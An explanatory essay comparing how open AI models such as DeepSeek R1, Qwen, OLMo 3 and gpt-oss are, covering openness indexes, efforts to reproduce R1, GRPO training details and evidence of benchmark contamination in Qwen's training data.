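Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index. They grade each system as open, partial or closed on 14 criteria, which the index's *main-database* lists. Five cover the availability of data, weights and training code, six documentation, and three access, including the licence. Each model family normally gets one entry, based on its newest version and largest size.

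The European Open Source AI Index of 27 August 2026 lists 123 entries, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, is first and Ai2's OLMo is fourth. DeepSeek-R1 is 66th, DeepSeek V3.2 is 74th and Qwen is 118th.

A system's exact rank means little. If the 14 criteria count equally, three possible grades for each allow only 29 different totals, so many of the 123 systems must tie. The twelve entries from XVERSE in 90th place to BitNet in 101st are in reverse alphabetical order, which is presumably how the site breaks ties.

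Qwen's position is also a poor guide to the Qwen models most people download. It is below Meta's Llama 4, in 86th place, although Llama's licence is more restrictive than Apache 2.0. In the April 2025 entry for QwQ-32B, the auditors credited Alibaba with open weights for both the base and finished models, an approved licence and fairly good documentation of its code. They have a rule about using the newest and largest models, so they may since have switched to one of the restricted or online-only Max models. If so, the ranking is little help in judging Qwen3.6-27B.

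The entries can also be out of date. In December 2025, the R1 entry still described the model as having no peer-reviewed paper, although *Nature* had published one that September.

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a second index on 1 December 2025. It awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Up to six points are for availability, with three for access to the weights and three for their licence. Up to 12 are for transparency, with six for training data (averaged over pretraining and post-training) and six for methods and code. On the current leaderboard, OLMo 3 shares the top score of 89 with several other models. It has 16 points, and loses two because its data licence requires users to credit the source.

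Artificial Analysis uses DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 and others as examples in its scoring guide, so most of their marks are public. The ranges below add up those marks and allow for the ones the guide does not give:

| Model | Weights and licence (of 6) | Data (of 6) | Methods disclosed (of 3) | Code (of 3) | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 44 or 50 |
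| Qwen3 | 6 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 39 to 50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | 0 | Not given | Not given | At least 33 |

DeepSeek gets full marks for what it lets people do with V3.2 but none for what it discloses about the training data, a difference that an overall score in the forties doesn't show. Someone choosing a model to run on a company's own servers needs only the marks for permitted use, on which V3.2 equals OLMo 3. The marks for data disclosure matter when checking whether a test question was in the training data.

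Adding points also lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. A model with all its data and training code published, but with every part restricted to non-commercial use, would score 11 of 18 points, or 61, and rank above DeepSeek V3.2, although no business could use it. It would not qualify for any MOF class. The two measures also differ on a real model, BLOOM. White and colleagues refuse to call it open because its licence restricts certain uses, while the European index ranks BLOOMZ, an assistant built on BLOOM, third.

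Scores for derivative models can mislead in another way. Skywork-OR1 ranks 15th in the European index, far above DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, even though its developer built it on a model that DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. Skywork may have documented its own additions well, but it could not document pretraining data that Alibaba never disclosed.

Artificial Analysis does not treat a score of 100 as the goal, and notes that competition, safety or regulation can justify not releasing everything. Its component scores are more useful than the total.

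### The same gaps in OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0 and called the models "open-weight", although "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. Artificial Analysis described the release as having "minimal disclosure otherwise", and gave both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 zero for pretraining and post-training data. gpt-oss-120b ranks 61st in the European index, five places above R1. It falls in the G7's Open Weights tier with R1 and Qwen3, and fails the OSAID for the same reason they do.

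Chinese developers are therefore not unusual in withholding data and code. Artificial Analysis describes DeepSeek as unusually open about its methods, and says that R1 sped up progress by showing other developers how DeepSeek had built it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies rather than models, found that the five open-weight developers it studied were more transparent on average than the eight closed ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still finished in the bottom half.

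## Scientific openness: what can be checked without the training data

The definitions and indexes record what a developer has published. How much science this allows depends on the kind of work. Researchers do five main things with someone else's model:

| Use | Components needed | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine its behaviour and internals | Weights and inference code, plus checkpoints to see how an ability developed | Yes, but no checkpoints | Yes for downloadable models, but no checkpoints |
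| Reuse its method | A detailed report, preferably with code | Yes, in unusual detail, but no training code | Partly |
| Check its maker's claims | Weights and test settings for benchmark scores; data, code and logs for claims about training | Scores only | Scores only |
| Retrain it | All the data, the code that prepared it and the training code | No | No |
| Trace its abilities to its data | All the data, in searchable form | No | No |

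The DeepSeek and Qwen releases both support research on the models themselves well. With the weights, a researcher can measure and alter activity inside the network, and repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model. A customer of an online service sees only the text a model produces, and the provider may change or withdraw that model.

DeepSeek's methods have also spread widely. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, September 2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

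### What OLMo 3 adds

Ai2's OLMo 3 supports all five uses. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released together with:

- Dolma 3, the data for the base model. The main mix has about 6 trillion tokens, and Ai2 also published the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens behind it. Smaller sets cover a middle stage, which concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage with long documents.
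- Dolci, the post-training data: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning.
- Code for removing duplicates, mixing the data, training, evaluating the models and filtering test questions out of the data.
- Intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

Ai2 also offers a sample of 150 billion pretraining tokens for people with less computing power. A university group could train one small model on the full sample and another on the sample with one kind of document removed, then compare them.

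Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the strongest model in the family, is competitive with Qwen3-32B, although Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens. It scores higher than Qwen on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%), but lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (57.5% to 67.3%), and on the programming test LiveCodeBench (83.3% to 90.2%). Ettinger and colleagues also list "DeepSeek R1" among the models it beats, but their results are for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the answers of the full 671-billion-parameter R1.

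*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that requires the complete training data. It searches the 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, behind the earlier OLMo 2 32B. An index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. When OLMo answers a question, the tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the data. It keeps the ones least likely to occur by chance and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

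In one case OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and OLMoTrace found a step of its solution, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not show that the document caused the answer. An answer with no match is not necessarily original, either. In a test on computer code reported in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables broke up the exact matches, and on passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool at ranking the true source first.

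DeepSeek and Alibaba could build the same tool for their own models. Nobody else can.

### Fully open models in China

Chinese groups have published fully open models too. Renmin University released YuLan-Mini in December 2024 with its training code, intermediate checkpoints and a breakdown of the data for each training phase. MAP-Neo, a bilingual Chinese-English model from May 2024, came with its training corpus, the code used to clean it, and checkpoints. The research community M-A-P, the Chinese company 01.AI and universities in China and abroad built it together.

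The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) started OpenSeek in 2025, inviting outsiders to help build an open model that would surpass DeepSeek's. Its first model, OpenSeek-Small, also released in 2025, is far smaller than DeepSeek's models. The table compares its training computation with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using the same rough formula as for the EU threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Computation relative to V4 Pro |
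|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 5.8 trillion | 1/9 |
| MAP-Neo | 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 1/50 |
| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/600 |
| OpenSeek-Small | 0.4 billion | 0.7 trillion | 1/6,000 |

Groups in China can therefore release fully open models, but none has yet released one near the size of DeepSeek's. A scientist who wants to study abilities that appear only in the largest models has to use open weights without the training data.

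### Reproducing R1 from its description

Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face started *Open R1*, a project to build what it called "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline", including the training code and the problems and most of the settings for reinforcement learning. Hugging Face planned to train small models on R1's answers, repeat the reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero (an earlier version trained without worked examples), and then repeat the whole process from a base model.

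Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update reports that after a week the team had matched DeepSeek's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In May 2025 the team completed the first step, using 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 to train a small model about as good as DeepSeek's equivalent. This confirmed that R1's solutions are good training material, but it is little evidence of how DeepSeek made R1, because R1 itself supplied the solutions. The later steps remained unfinished, and a 2026 listing on the software index Ecosyste.ms showed the project still labeled "work in progress" after seven months without a change.

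Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested the reinforcement learning more directly in *DAPO* (2025). In GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question (16 for R1), and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely.

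A limit called clipping keeps each update small. At the usual setting of 0.2, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than before. This favours what the model already tends to write, because a token with a 1% chance can reach only 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance can reach 100%.

Yu and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and got 30% on the 2024 AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. They reached 50% after several changes, including raising the upper clipping limit to 0.28 so that the probability of unlikely tokens could increase more. They published their code and data.

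DeepSeek disclosed its own settings in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a clipping limit of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which allows a token to become eleven times as likely in one update. They warned that a low value can harm performance. The January paper had left this information out, and outsiders had spent months working out that the setting mattered.

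### Qwen's mathematics and the contamination problem

Most of these replications started from Qwen models, whose training data is undisclosed. If that data included test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination, a model could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Shao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while scoring its answers at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the answers were scored correctly, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research. Random scores should have taught the model nothing, since they give every answer an advantage of zero on average. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse.

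Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explained why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's results. The model often works through problems by writing computer code, and it does better when it uses this method. Clipping strengthens behaviors a model already has, so random rewards could make Qwen2.5-Math write code more often without teaching it any mathematics.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination and tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from its first 60%.

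| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the model could not have seen the last two tests. The sharp drop is strong evidence that its training data included MATH-500 problems. It does not show that Alibaba put them there deliberately, because public code repositories contain the problems and their solutions.

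Wu and colleagues then tested whether contamination explained the gains from random rewards. They generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorised answers.

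This second conclusion is less secure because long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also traced part of the gain to the chat format used in the tests, which lowered the untrained model's score. Training largely restored the score the model could already reach without that format.

Other researchers disagree about the mechanism:

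- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory account. Its hypothesis is that random rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers, and the study looks for the switch in the model's layers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on how random rewards change the variety of a model's answers. It also points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to the wording of prompts, which makes experiments hard to compare.
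- *Checking the Checkers* includes a direct objection to the contamination account: some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too. The survey treats the question as open, but notes that the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

Alibaba could search its training data to find out which test problems it contained. Finding out whether those problems caused the gains would probably require training a similar model without them, which outsiders could do with OLMo's data and code. Ettinger and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for releasing OLMo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models and problems for reinforcement learning experiments. They removed problems that overlapped with the earlier training data.

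The dispute also weakens the evidence from replications of R1, since a gain on an old test may partly reflect material Qwen memorized in training. DeepSeek faced the same uncertainty when it tried to show that reinforcement learning works on a model not trained on reasoning traces. Its researchers could not inspect Alibaba's data, so they relied on the release date and chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Their trained version scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own assistant version. Because the test is newer than the model, this is better evidence for DeepSeek's method than a gain on MATH-500 would be.

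### What the *Nature* review obtained

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and toned down its descriptions of the model as humanlike. The paper's supplement reports that turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $294,000. The base model had cost nearly $6 million.

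The supplement describes the post-training data in much more detail than the pretraining data. It reports 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems for reinforcement learning, and about 800,000 examples for fine-tuning. For one set of programming problems it also gives the sources, with 5,151 from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder.

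DeepSeek also says it tried to prevent contamination by deleting any text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million pretraining texts in mathematics alone. The researchers admit that this misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated. They therefore tried R1 on the 2025 AIME, where it solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 exam. The small drop suggests that R1's mathematical ability is mostly real, and anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

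Guo and colleagues released samples of the post-training data, but not the full datasets or the training code. Without these, outsiders cannot resolve even simple discrepancies. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total, which Guo and colleagues equate to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the four reasoning categories in the paper's data table add up to only 80,000. Perhaps the table describes a different version of the dataset, or one of the figures is wrong.

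The reviewers also had to rely on DeepSeek's word about whether it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as media reports had suggested. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, told *Nature* (in an article republished by Scientific American) that he could not be 100% sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek would not have needed such examples. Replications can show that a method is sufficient, but not what DeepSeek did.

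People who examined the paper disagree about how much it achieved. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the algorithms. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, by an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the paper, argues that journals should require structured documentation of data and independent audits. Other teams have now used the algorithms successfully, which supports Kambhampati's point, but the critic is right that nobody outside DeepSeek has been able to check the data.

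### Why developers withhold data

Copyright is the most obvious legal reason for withholding texts or refusing to list them, and personal information is another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted, private and toxic text in the training data easier to find.

Consent and contracts can also restrict publication. Some of the prompts used in R1's helpfulness training came from users who had agreed to share their data "for the purpose of model improvement", but not necessarily to have it published. DeepSeek's contracts with data suppliers may also forbid redistribution.

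The main commercial reason for withholding training data is the one Blankvoort and Dingemanse suspected, that a carefully selected dataset is an advantage over competitors. Publishing DeepSeek's data would also let OpenAI search it for text generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says is common on the web pages it collected.

These reasons don't apply equally to all data. Ai2, a non-profit with no chatbot business to protect, accepted the legal risk of publishing trillions of tokens of web text and scientific papers. DeepSeek might reasonably refuse to publish its e-books. It would have more trouble justifying secrecy about contest problems that are already on public websites, since it could list their names and numbers without copying the text.

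### How far the releases count as open science

Supporters of DeepSeek and Qwen can point to a large body of research that would not exist without their weights, including the contamination studies. Wu and colleagues could test Qwen for memorised problems and retrain it because Alibaba had released it. Closed laboratories allow much less of this research. DeepSeek's papers also save other researchers time by describing failures, such as its unsuccessful attempt to improve reasoning with the kind of tree search AlphaGo used to play Go.

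Supporters add that few groups could retrain these models even with the data, which is true of the largest ones. But a national research programme could afford to train a model like OLMo 3 32B, which took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, and R1's post-training cost about a tenth as much. Many uses of data need no retraining. OLMoTrace, for example, searches 4.6 trillion tokens on a single machine with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

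The case for calling the releases scientifically open is good for research on what a model can do, but weak for research on why it can do it. Anyone can measure R1's score on a new exam. But outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's account of data they have never seen if they want to attribute that score to reinforcement learning rather than to something in the pretraining data.

DeepSeek could reduce that dependence by releasing the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, without releasing its pretraining data. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, so together they would probably take up less than 20 gigabytes. R1's weights, which DeepSeek already offers for download, are more than thirty times that size.
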